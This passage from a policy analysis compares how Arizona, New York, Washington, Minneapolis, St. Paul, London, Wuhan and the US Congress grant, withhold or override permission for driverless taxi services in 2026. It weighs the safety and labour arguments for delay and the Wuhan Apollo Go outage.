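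Arizona once stopped an operator under even lighter rules. In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself with an employee behind the wheel, killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe. At the time, Arizona regulated self-driving cars mainly through the governor's executive orders, and a company testing with a person at the wheel needed no special permit. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests in a letter to its chief executive.

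The governor did not have to give notice, allow time for repairs or wait for a review. In Texas, a similar death would meet the standard of serious bodily injury, but TxDMV would still have to let the company try to fix the fault first. The newer law gives the state a formal permit that it can withdraw, but the process is slower.

However, Arizona's approach depended heavily on one politician. Ducey welcomed Uber's cars in 2016 after California revoked their registrations, and acted against them only after someone died. Uber had paused its tests in every city before the letter arrived, so the order only prevented a restart. Uber closed its Arizona test programme that May without contesting the suspension, which left the governor's authority untested.

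At the April 2026 hearing, Austin officials proposed something between the two systems, in which the state would let TxDMV restrict a company's operations immediately after a serious crash. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

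## New York, Washington, Boston and Minneapolis: permission withheld or contested

A state law had already let robotaxis onto Austin's streets, but New York City, Washington and Minneapolis do not yet have paid driverless rides. Waymo has tested in those three cities only with a person at the wheel. In 2026 politicians in New York and Washington dropped or rejected plans to allow paid driverless rides. Minneapolis's city council tried to require a person in every robotaxi, but the mayor stopped it.

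### New York: a state law and a city licence

New York's traffic law requires a driver to keep at least one hand on the wheel while the car is moving, and the state has allowed tests of self-driving cars only with a licensed person in the driver's seat. Companies also need a city permit to test in New York City. Waymo got its first permit in August 2025, according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Its pilot had eight cars and lapsed on 31 March 2026. Three weeks later, Zipper wrote in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026) that Mayor Zohran Mamdani was "showing no eagerness to revive it".

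In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul included in a budget proposal a change to state law that would have let companies apply to run paid pilots with nobody at the wheel, but only outside New York City. An automated news summary, Particle.news' *Hochul Withdraws Robotaxi Plan Outside NYC, Stalling Waymo’s Push Into New York*, lists a $1 million application fee and $5 million in financial security among the terms.

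Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February. A spokesperson told Korosec (2026, *New York hits the brakes on robotaxi expansion plan*) that "the support was not there to advance this proposal". Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) reports that lawmakers and unions had objected. It found the timing odd because neither house of the legislature had yet published its response to the budget. TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reports that Waymo said it would seek approval from the legislature instead.

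Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, gives the taxi lobby most of the credit, alongside Mamdani and the unions. This explanation fits the city better than the state, because Hochul's plan would not have brought robotaxis to New York City, where the taxi owners operate. The owners may still have feared that Buffalo or Albany would set a precedent.

Even if the state dropped its driver requirement statewide, Waymo would still need licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission to charge fares in New York City. The commission licenses drivers, cars and the companies that dispatch them, and the city has limited new licences for ride-hailing cars since 2018. San Francisco has never had the power to license robotaxis, because California gave it to a state commission. New York's legislature could also decide to take this power away from the city.

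### Washington: a bill that got stricter and cheaper

Washington has no state government, so its council makes both state-level and city-level decisions, subject to review by Congress. The city allows only tests with an operator in the car. Its transport department, DDOT, was supposed to create a permit for driverless tests but had not done so when Charles Allen, chair of the council's transport committee, introduced a bill on 1 May 2026.

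DDOT had also missed an autumn 2022 deadline for a study of how to accommodate the cars safely, and the study was still unfinished in February 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Allen wanted to see the study before moving forward and blamed the mayor, Muriel Bowser, for the missing permits. An official in Bowser's administration denied that it was to blame.

Allen's bill, the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026), would have made DDOT the licensing body. It defined unreasonable risk, a term that California's rules leave undefined, as risk greater than that of "a human driver of average competence". DDOT could also have refused a permit because of how a company's cars had behaved in another city.

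The committee heard more than 80 witnesses over ten hours in July. Allen then revised the bill, and Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, compared the two versions:

| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet limit | 200 cars per company until 2028, then more with DDOT's approval | 200 per company and 800 citywide, unless the council passes a new law |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
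| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per car |
| Mileage charge | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| If DDOT misses its deadline | DDOT must explain the delay | The application counts as approved |
| Wheelchair-accessible cars | No fixed share of the fleet | 20% of each fleet by 2034 |
| Drivers | Retraining money and a study of job losses | Retraining money and a right to bargain collectively |

A company with 200 cars would have paid $6 million in initial fees under the May version and $165,000 under the November one. In return for the lower fees, it would have had to accept a permanent limit on its fleet.

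The revised bill gave ride-hail drivers a right to organize, which federal labour law generally denies to independent contractors, but it also cut their retraining money. The May version put half of the mileage charge, or 7.5 cents a mile, toward retraining drivers, the Star-Telegram reported. The November version halved the charge and gave drivers a quarter of it, less than 2 cents a mile, for the first three years and nothing after that.

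Allen published the revision on 10 November. Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* that the bill died in a committee vote two days later. California's freeway ban on Waymo was not yet public, so it probably did not affect the vote.

Supporters had argued that the cars could make streets safer and give disabled people better access to rides. Allen's letter to the council also acknowledged risks, including congestion, lost transit riders and lost jobs. Opponents talked more about jobs. Janeese Lewis George, a council member and by October the presumptive next mayor, said Washington faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*).

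Two days is a short time to study a rewritten bill, though "rushing" is a strange word for one under which, by Rogers's estimate, paid rides would probably not have started before 2028. Unions also had more bargaining power before the council legalized the cars than they would have afterwards. In July, Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026) speculated that they were holding out for a better deal and that a Lewis George victory would strengthen their position. The council's two-year session ends this month, so supporters will need a new bill in 2027.

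### Minneapolis: a monitor in every car

Minnesota has no statute on driverless cars, so their opponents in Minneapolis were the ones who needed new legislation. Waymo has been testing there since last winter with people at the wheel. A state task force formed in 2019 recommended in 2025 that Minnesota allow cars without drivers, under new regulations. Legislators drafted rules the following spring but passed none, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues* (2026).

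Several council members then proposed an ordinance to take effect in October 2027. It would have required companies to get a city licence and to put a "human monitor" behind the wheel of each car. The monitor would have needed a driver's licence and been paid at least the minimum wage. Robin Wonsley, one of the ordinance's main supporters, called this "very basic protection" while the council worked on fuller rules. Waymo called it a "de facto ban".

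Waymo's description is close to the truth for a commercial service. Minneapolis's minimum wage is a little over $16 an hour, so a monitor would add almost $400 a day to the cost of running a car around the clock, and Waymo would lose the main saving from automation. The monitor could be useful, for example by moving a car that had stopped in front of a fire engine. But the ordinance would have done less for today's drivers than its supporters implied, because its main terms did not reserve the new jobs for them.

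The Minneapolis City Council passed the driverless rideshare ordinance on 1 October with seven of its 13 members in favour. CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance* reported the mayor's veto. On 15 October the council voted 7 to 5 to override it, short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley promised another attempt.

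It is unclear whether the city had the authority to pass the rule, as MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026) noted. Minnesota's traffic code applies uniformly across the state and forbids conflicting local rules. Waymo could argue that a requirement to put someone behind the wheel is a traffic rule. The city could answer that it was licensing a business that carries passengers, as cities have long done with taxis, and that the state has no law on driverless cars for the rule to conflict with. Because of the veto, no court has to decide this yet.

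Frey also had a political objection. His spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" and warned that it would tempt the state to override the city. Minnesota had done that to Minneapolis two years earlier. In March 2024 the council overrode Frey's veto of a minimum pay rate for Uber and Lyft drivers. The companies threatened to leave, and in May the legislature set a lower statewide rate and barred cities from setting their own. A strict robotaxi ordinance could likewise have led the state to take away powers the city might otherwise have used for milder rules. But the legislature might take those powers away even if the city holds back.

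### St. Paul and Boston: studies first

The day before the failed override, the council in neighbouring St. Paul told its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections. The commission must first consult disability advocates and ride-hail drivers, among others. Council president Rebecca Noecker said a monitor requirement was possible but that it was too early to say, according to MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026). She thought the city had "breathing room" because Waymo was not yet "literally at our door".

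The study imposes no requirements on Waymo that the company could challenge or the state could override. It also gives St. Paul no protection if Waymo launches before the commission reports.

In 2025, Boston councillors proposed a city study and a requirement for a human operator in each car. It is unclear whether that proposal is still under consideration. In August 2026, Fischer and Reinstein (2026) wrote in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* that major East Coast cities had yet to authorize robotaxis widely.

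### Who wants what

Unions have been the most consistent opponents of the cars, and many of their members don't drive taxis. Teamsters Local 639, which represents UPS drivers around Washington, objected that Allen's bill was "very broad" (Velazquez, 2026). The bill covered goods as well as passengers, so it could have led to driverless delivery vans. Bus and rail workers also testified. The machinists' union opposed the bill "as written" and asked for amendments (IAM Union, 2026), which suggests that it might have accepted a different bill. The Teamsters had already made such a bargain at San Francisco's airport.

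Ride-hail drivers have more to lose personally, since many have bought a car for the work. In Minnesota, more than half of ride-hail drivers are immigrants. Many taxi owners in New York have a different stake because they own medallions, tradeable permits whose value depends on the city limiting competition.

Uber's position is less clear. A drivers' group linked to the company cheered when Hochul withdrew the New York plan. Uber wants driverless cars to arrive in stages, while Waymo wants a faster route, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). A slow rollout protects Uber's drivers for a while and also protects Uber from a competitor that doesn't need drivers.

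Some disabled people stand to gain from robotaxis sooner than others. Blind people often can't drive, and ride-hail drivers sometimes refuse passengers with guide dogs. The American Foundation for the Blind reported in its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) that 74% of people who are blind or have low vision thought the development of driverless cars was important, compared with 41% of sighted people. But only 49% of blind people who had used one found it fully accessible. Some struggled to find the car or got out far from their destination.

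Wheelchair users have less reason to want robotaxis soon, because most of the vehicles cannot carry them in their chairs. Under Allen's revised bill, they might have had to wait until 2032 for the first accessible driverless cars. The foundation wanted the service to come to Washington, but with accessibility rules in place from the start, "not after thousands of vehicles are already on the road".

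Road-safety groups are divided over robotaxis. Mothers Against Drunk Driving has worked with Waymo, whose cars can take drinkers home, while Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has pressed for stricter federal standards before the cars are deployed more widely.

Waymo has spent heavily without yet winning approval in New York or Washington:

- In New York it has spent about $1.8 million since 2019 on lobbying the governor and state lawmakers, by the estimate in SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026).
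- In Washington it was paying two outside lobbying firms $10,000 a month each in early 2026, or $240,000 a year at that rate, on top of other lobbyists. One of the two was Holland & Knight, the law firm where Fischer and Reinstein work.
- It spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier and close to what Uber spent.

Axios reported that Waymo opposed the limit of 200 cars in Washington but did not seem worried by the mileage charge. Matt Walsh, its head of public policy in the east, said the company supported the "intent to fund workforce transition programs". A charge of a few cents a mile would probably hurt Waymo less than a limit that left its fleet too small to serve the city well.

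### Does waiting cost lives?

Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, so a city that keeps them out may have more crashes than it would if it allowed them. The difference depends on how large the fleet would be.

If each car in the largest fleet that Washington's November bill would have allowed, 800 cars, drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 44 million miles a year. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about one death every two years over that distance. The fleet could therefore save at most about one life every two years, even if it never killed anyone and every mile replaced a mile of human driving. In practice, some of those miles would be empty trips between passengers, and some riders would otherwise have taken the train.

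The reduction in injuries would be larger. If every company's cars were as safe as Waymo's and avoided two injury crashes per million miles, a fleet of 800 would prevent almost 90 such crashes a year. Losing that benefit is a real drawback of waiting.

Advocates of a quick start could object that this counts only the first years. If starting a year later delays every later stage by a year, the city also loses a year of benefits when the fleet is much bigger. That would be a good reason to worry about Washington's permanent limit. But a late starter may catch up, because it gets more mature software and can copy rules that worked elsewhere. Waymo also has a limited number of cars. If it cannot use 200 of them in Washington, it can send them to another city, where they will replace human drivers. Washington still has more crashes than it might have had, but the country as a whole keeps much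 of the safety benefit.

So the argument that delay causes deaths is weak against a single city's short pause before a small pilot. It is much stronger against keeping a proven service out indefinitely, or against many large cities waiting at once.

### Does waiting protect drivers?

Keeping the cars out does protect drivers' income for as long as it lasts. Rogers estimates that a third or more of a fleet may be off the road at any time for charging, cleaning and repairs. The remaining two-thirds of an 800-car fleet would provide about 90,000 hours of service a week, equal to 3,000 people driving 30 hours each. Fischer and Reinstein put the number of gig workers in Washington at about 35,000, including people who do other work, so the fleet could do the work of a little under a tenth of them. Drivers would lose less work if cheaper or more pleasant rides attracted new passengers.

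Supporters of restrictions in Minnesota also cite the wider economy. Hwa Jeong Kim, a St. Paul council member, pointed to an estimate that ride-hail drivers generate $561 million in economic output across the state. That figure doesn't measure how much Minnesota would lose if robotaxis replaced drivers, because some drivers would find other work and passengers who saved money on fares would spend it on something else. Jamal Osman, a Minneapolis council member, made the better point that drivers spend their earnings locally while money paid to Waymo goes "back to Silicon Valley".

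Retraining money from the revised Washington bill would have replaced little of this income. At 44 million miles a year, the drivers' share of the mileage charge comes to about $820,000 before administrative costs, or $23 for each of the 35,000 gig workers. If the money went only to the few thousand most affected, it might pay for a short course, but it would not support them through several months out of work.

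Waiting is therefore easier to justify if officials use the time to prepare, and their record is poor. Washington's study was more than three years late. Minnesota's task force took about six years to make recommendations, which the legislature then failed to enact. New York City let its eight-car pilot lapse and lost a chance to watch the cars on its own streets. Delay gave these places time to write rules on data, depots, emergency access and wheelchairs before a company had a fleet to defend, but so far none of them has done so.

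A pause with a deadline and a list of questions would be easier to defend. St. Paul has such a list, and Allen's revised bill included deadlines, under which DDOT could no longer block a company by failing to decide.

### Why a launch is easier to stop than a fleet

Opponents of driverless cars won in New York and Washington with less support than they had in Minneapolis, where they lost. The difference lies in what the law says if nobody acts:

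| | Are driverless rides legal if nobody acts? | What failed in 2026 | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | No | A plan to allow pilots outside New York City | The governor withdrew it before any vote |
| Washington | No | A bill to license the cars | One committee vote |
| Minneapolis | Unclear | An ordinance requiring a monitor | Seven votes to override a veto, when nine were needed |

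Allen's bill needed approval from the committee and the full council, the mayor's signature, a 30-day review by Congress and money in the city budget. Opponents could stop it at any of these steps. Even a tied committee vote is enough to stop a bill, because it needs a majority to pass. In Minneapolis, supporters of restrictions faced the same difficulty, and a majority of the council was not enough to overcome it.

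Once a fleet is running with permission, it stays on the road by default. A council that wanted to remove it would have to pass a law through all of those steps, against the wishes of regular riders and depot workers. The company would also have a permit and, usually, a right to notice and a hearing before losing it. In states such as Texas, the council would have no power to pass such a law.

A regulator can remove a fleet without a vote, as California's DMV did with Cruise. But the DMV needed a legal ground, and the grounds in its rules concern safety and honesty, not drivers' jobs. Before a launch, a legislator can vote no for any reason, including jobs. People who want to protect drivers, or to make companies pay for retraining, therefore have most of their bargaining power before the first paid ride.

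## London and Wuhan: cities with a formal part in licensing

Unlike San Francisco, London can refuse a driverless taxi service before the first paid ride, when refusal is easiest, but it could not stop a service already running. In Wuhan, a city in central China, the search company Baidu built up a large driverless fleet under a system that gives city departments a say at every stage. After at least 100 of the cars stopped in the road on a single evening, the fleet was off the streets for four months.

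### Two ways to run a self-driving taxi in London

Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport body, licenses taxis and private hire cars, the category that includes Uber. A company can offer rides in a self-driving car under a private hire licence only if a licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible for the car. To carry passengers without that driver, the company needs a permit for automated passenger services (APS) under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

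| | Private hire licence | APS permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | TfL | The national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) |
| TfL's part | Makes the decision | Must consent |
| Must a driver sit in the car? | Yes | No |
| Use in London so far | Uber and the British start-up Wayve, since 3 September 2026 | None known |

Companies have been able to apply for APS permits since 15 May 2026, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a transport department official to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. Testing without passengers needs no licence or permit, provided a competent person is ready to take over. The national code of practice encourages companies to talk to TfL first but does not require it.

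### The consent rule

The DVSA may not grant a permit for a taxi-like service unless every taxi licensing authority in the proposed area consents. In London that authority is TfL. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes the usual course of an application:

1. The company discusses its plan with TfL. This stage has no time limit, and the company can still change the plan.
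2. The company applies to the DVSA, which asks for TfL's consent once it is content for the application to proceed.
3. TfL has six weeks to answer yes or no, counting the day of the request. If the request came on 1 December, TfL would have until 11 January.
4. If TfL refuses in time and gives written reasons, the application ends. If it misses the deadline or gives no written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.
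5. If TfL consents, the DVSA still decides whether to grant the permit.

TfL therefore can't block a company by doing nothing. Washington's revised robotaxi bill placed the same limit on the city's own transport department. TfL also can't attach conditions to its approval, so it has to bargain in the first stage. A company that expects a refusal has good reason to shrink its service area or move its pick-up points before it applies.

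The Act does not list grounds for refusal. The guidance suggests that authorities might consider local transport policy, fleet size, hours, accessibility, and what the cars do between trips. The London mayor's transport strategy aims to cut traffic by up to 15% and to have people make 80% of trips by public transport, on foot or by bicycle, according to CILT(UK)'s *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*. TfL could plausibly cite those targets to refuse a fleet of thousands of cars that drive empty for part of the day, but they would be a weak reason to refuse a fleet of 15.

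A company that is refused has no specific right of appeal. It could use the authority's own procedures, and could presumably ask a court to review a refusal it thought unreasonable.

A separate national body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, decides whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and in which places and conditions. TfL does not have to assess this, but the guidance does not forbid it to consider safety. Connick defends this division of roles, arguing that safety standards should be the same nationwide, and says the government has no plans to change it. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had recommended national permits partly because existing taxi licences are poorly suited to driverless cars.

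TfL's power is much weaker after a launch. A company that wants to add cars needs TfL's consent again, which gives the city some control over fleet size. But the DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit without TfL's agreement, and TfL has no such power. If a fleet began blocking ambulances, TfL would have to persuade the DVSA to act, much as San Francisco has to persuade California's DMV. The first permits will at least be short, lasting about 12 to 18 months when the law allows up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*.

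### What TfL has decided so far

*Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported that in April 2026 TfL was warning that no self-driving vehicle met its licensing standards for paid rides, while the government hurried to open the new permit scheme. Andy Lord, who heads TfL, told the London Assembly that none met the standards for private hire licences, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*.

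By August TfL had approved a service by Uber and Wayve with a licensed driver in every car. The approval covers up to 15 cars for a year, according to London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The service opened with 12 cars on an app that has 45,000 other licensed drivers. TfL used its ordinary licensing power, so companies can infer little from the approval about when TfL would consent to a car without a driver.

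It is unclear which companies have applied for an APS permit in London. The trade body techUK said TfL had received "pilot applications" but did not name the applicants or the legal route. Waymo has tested in the City of London, and Baidu hopes to open a service in 2027. No operator had completed the first stage of the APS process there by early September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). TfL does not seem to have announced a decision on any driverless permit since.

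The government had promised robotaxis in London by spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by failing to produce guidelines for companies. Kersley (2026) spoke to TfL insiders and the companies for *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* and found a more complicated story that included infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and problems with the technology.

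The consent rule also casts doubt on the simple version. Companies could apply without TfL's guidelines, and if the DVSA had then asked TfL for consent, TfL would have been treated as consenting unless it replied within six weeks. But a company without guidelines has to guess what would satisfy TfL, and a wrong guess could end its application, so it might reasonably prefer to wait.

In October, TfL still had no date for its guidance, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee wants applicants to show how they will share data, protect passengers and work with emergency crews. It noted that the cars on trial could not carry wheelchairs and doubted that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets. According to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges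 TfL Fleet Cap* (2026), the committee also wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits itself and cap fleets under the full rules planned for 2027. That would close the gap in TfL's power after a launch, but TfL would also have to monitor the fleets.

### How a Chinese city issues permits

China's national rules of 2021 set out how companies may test self-driving cars and carry passengers in them on a trial basis. Cities then write detailed rules of their own. One recent example comes from Xiamen, a port in the south-east, in the draft 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026). It has three stages:

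- **Road testing.** The company tests its software on roads that the city has designated.
- **Demonstration application.** The cars carry people or goods as a trial.
- **Demonstration operation.** The cars do the same as a commercial service.

Xiamen's industry bureau coordinates the work and checks that each model has the national approval it needs. The transport bureau oversees commercial service, while the traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with crashes. Wuhan's procedure may differ in detail.

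Under the Xiamen draft, the three departments must also promote the self-driving industry. This is normal in China, where large cities compete to host it. Shanghai's plan, *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026), sets a target of more than 6 million passenger trips by 2027 and calls for an industrial cluster with international influence. Wuhan probably backed Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, for similar reasons. It is a carmaking city and home to the state-owned manufacturer Dongfeng, so it stands to gain suppliers and jobs if the next generation of cars is self-driving.

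Wuhan became Apollo Go's largest driverless zone in China, at 3,000 square kilometres. At its peak, each car averaged 20 rides a day and the service made money per car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In 2024 some residents protested that the cars would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze new approvals for several months to calm them, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

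### The outage of 31 March 2026

Wuhan's police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that traffic and transport officials went out with the company's staff. A traffic officer said there were 100 or more cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

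The police reported no injuries and said that passengers had been able to get out safely, but some did not dare to. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past after his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. According to his account in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), calls to customer service went unanswered, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Videos online appeared to show other vehicles hitting stalled robotaxis from behind.

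The police blamed a suspected "system failure", a term that covers many possible causes. A recorded message in Lu's car mentioned a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central computers, and that the driving software itself had not failed. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily suggested the cars had stopped on purpose, as a safety response. The two explanations are compatible, and they resemble what happened in San Francisco's blackout, when Waymo's cars stalled waiting for remote staff. Stopping may be a sensible precaution when one car has a problem, but it is a poor one when 100 cars do it at once, especially in a live traffic lane. Zhu said the cars should have been able to pull over.

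### Four months off the road

The next day Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. Public accounts don't establish whether the city or the company decided on the halt. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish its findings.

On 14 April three national ministries told local governments to inspect their self-driving programmes and tighten supervision. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) linked the order to the Wuhan outage. Later that month Bloomberg's sources said China had frozen new permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* said Reuters could not verify the freeze at the time and the ministries did not comment.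 Apollo Go's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

The national review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that Apollo Go's cars had returned to three Wuhan districts by 3 August. They kept to the outskirts, where roads are simpler, and in one district customers waited a long time without getting a car. By early September Baidu had not explained the fault or what it had changed. The city does not seem to have published the findings it promised.

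On 28 July, while the Wuhan fleet was still out of service, the ride-hailing company Freenow announced that it would test Apollo Go's cars in London, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). TfL could not veto those tests, because the consent rule applies only when a company wants an APS permit.

### Does a city restrain an industry it wants?

Wuhan's experience suggests that official support for an industry doesn't necessarily prevent a long shutdown after a public failure. Apollo Go stopped operating within a day of the outage, whereas the DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise after its crash in San Francisco. Apollo Go's cars were off the road for four months and returned to only part of the city. But Wuhan had let a very large fleet develop, apparently before anyone outside Baidu knew that a single fault could stop so much of it. The city might have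 found the problem earlier if its permit process had covered how the cars would behave if they lost their connection.

Residents also cannot check whether Apollo Go solved the problem. The police gave a first explanation within hours, but the public learned of the national freeze through anonymous sources and never got a full account of the cause. This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a restart is careful. London's officials have been more open, arguing about the rules in published letters and public hearings, but companies still don't know what TfL will require, and the public doesn't know who has applied.

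TfL is more independent of the industry than Wuhan's departments appear to be, and the national government cannot overrule a properly reasoned refusal without changing the law. But TfL is not neutral, because robotaxis would compete with its buses and trains. The mayor has also said that new technology must not come at the expense of taxi drivers' livelihoods, TaxiPoint reports. The pressure to launch in Britain comes mainly from the national government, which expects self-driving vehicles to bring 38,000 jobs and £42 billion by 2035, according to Shoosmiths' *New scheme to fast track AV trials in 2026*.

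London is therefore a weak test of whether a city will restrain an industry that it wants, because its transport body has other priorities. London also has no known refusals, and the technology may partly explain its slow start. Wuhan is a better test, and there the clearest restraint on growth was the national freeze. The freeze also applied to cities where no fleet had failed, and at least one of them was still preparing for more cars. Chongqing issued rules for testing on motorways on 6 May, during the freeze, in *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (2026). The freeze stopped Chinese cities from admitting more robotaxis, whereas Texas had stopped its cities from restricting them.

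## Federal bills that would override states and cities

Congress could override California's authority over robotaxis, roughly as Texas has overridden Austin's. In February 2026 a House subcommittee narrowly backed a bill that would override part of that authority, but it had not become law by early December. The president can do much less alone, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

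### What existing law displaces

The U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* section on vehicle safety bars states and cities from setting their own vehicle standard only when a federal standard is in effect for "the same aspect of performance". California, for example, cannot require shorter stopping distances than the federal brake standard does. But NHTSA has no standard for how software should respond to a row of traffic cones, so this section does not stop a state from setting one. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court let people sue over trucks without antilock brakes because a lower court had suspended the relevant federal standard.

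The section also lets a government demand better performance from vehicles it obtains for its own use. A city that buys driverless buses could ask for more than the federal minimum.

A separate clause preserves common-law claims, the lawsuits for negligence or defective products that rest mainly on court decisions. A company cannot escape such a claim just because its car met every federal standard. In the airbag case against Honda in 2000, however, the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit could still fail if it obstructed a federal purpose. In 2011 the Court read that exception narrowly and allowed a suit against Mazda over a seat belt that federal rules permitted.

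Robotaxi permits have remained in force because there is no federal standard for automated driving and because much of what they control, such as where and when the cars operate, isn't vehicle performance. Courts also seem not to have tested whether federal law preempts these permits. OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 30103* counts 104 decisions that applied the section, the latest from November 2020.

Even without a new statute, NHTSA could limit what states can regulate. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to set "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If NHTSA adopted a binding test for construction zones, California could not enforce a different one. A dispute over a car that passed the federal test but still drove into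 a closure would be harder to resolve.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced in Congress on 5 February, would require a company to have a safety case before selling an automated driving system or putting it into interstate commerce. Once the company had one, no state or city could enforce a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction of that system. The company would write the safety case itself and give it to NHTSA on request, whereas California's DMV must be satisfied with the safety case before it grants a permit.

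The bill would keep state and local authority over traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, environmental law and general consumer protection, but this list omits driver licensing and taxi regulation. The bill would also preserve common-law liability.

States could no longer require their own reports of serious crashes unless their rule was identical to the federal one. California could still set its own terms for reporting minor crashes, such as a scraped bumper, but not fatal ones. Companies would report serious crashes to a federal database, normally within 30 days instead of the current five. State agencies could see the data but would have to protect what companies marked as confidential. The CPUC could probably still require reports on stalled cars, because most stalls involve no crash.

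A substitute text offered by Gus Bilirakis of Florida and dated 8 February (U.S. Congress, 2026) would also preserve authority over how vehicles operate, as long as that authority is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated system. It is unclear whether the subcommittee adopted this version.

No court has interpreted either text, but their wording suggests these results:

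| State or local act | Existing federal vehicle law | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| State must approve a safety case before deployment | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| DMV freeway restriction | Probably allowed | Open to challenge |
| Human monitor in every robotaxi | Probably allowed | Open to challenge; weakest for cars without a steering wheel |
| State's own serious-crash reports | Allowed | Barred unless identical to the federal rule |
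| Police notice for a traffic violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Taxi or passenger-carrier licence | Allowed | Unclear |
| Airport's contract terms | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Injured pedestrian's lawsuit | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |

Airport contracts look fairly safe because the bill covers only provisions with "the force and effect of law". But an airport that backed its terms with criminal penalties would still be at risk under the Supreme Court's reading of the same phrase in the Port of Los Angeles case.

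The subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributes the vote to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but the legislative tracker Congress Docket shows that the subcommittee only forwarded the bill to that committee. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had worked on the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Opponents objected to the preemption clause and to what they saw as weak reporting requirements.

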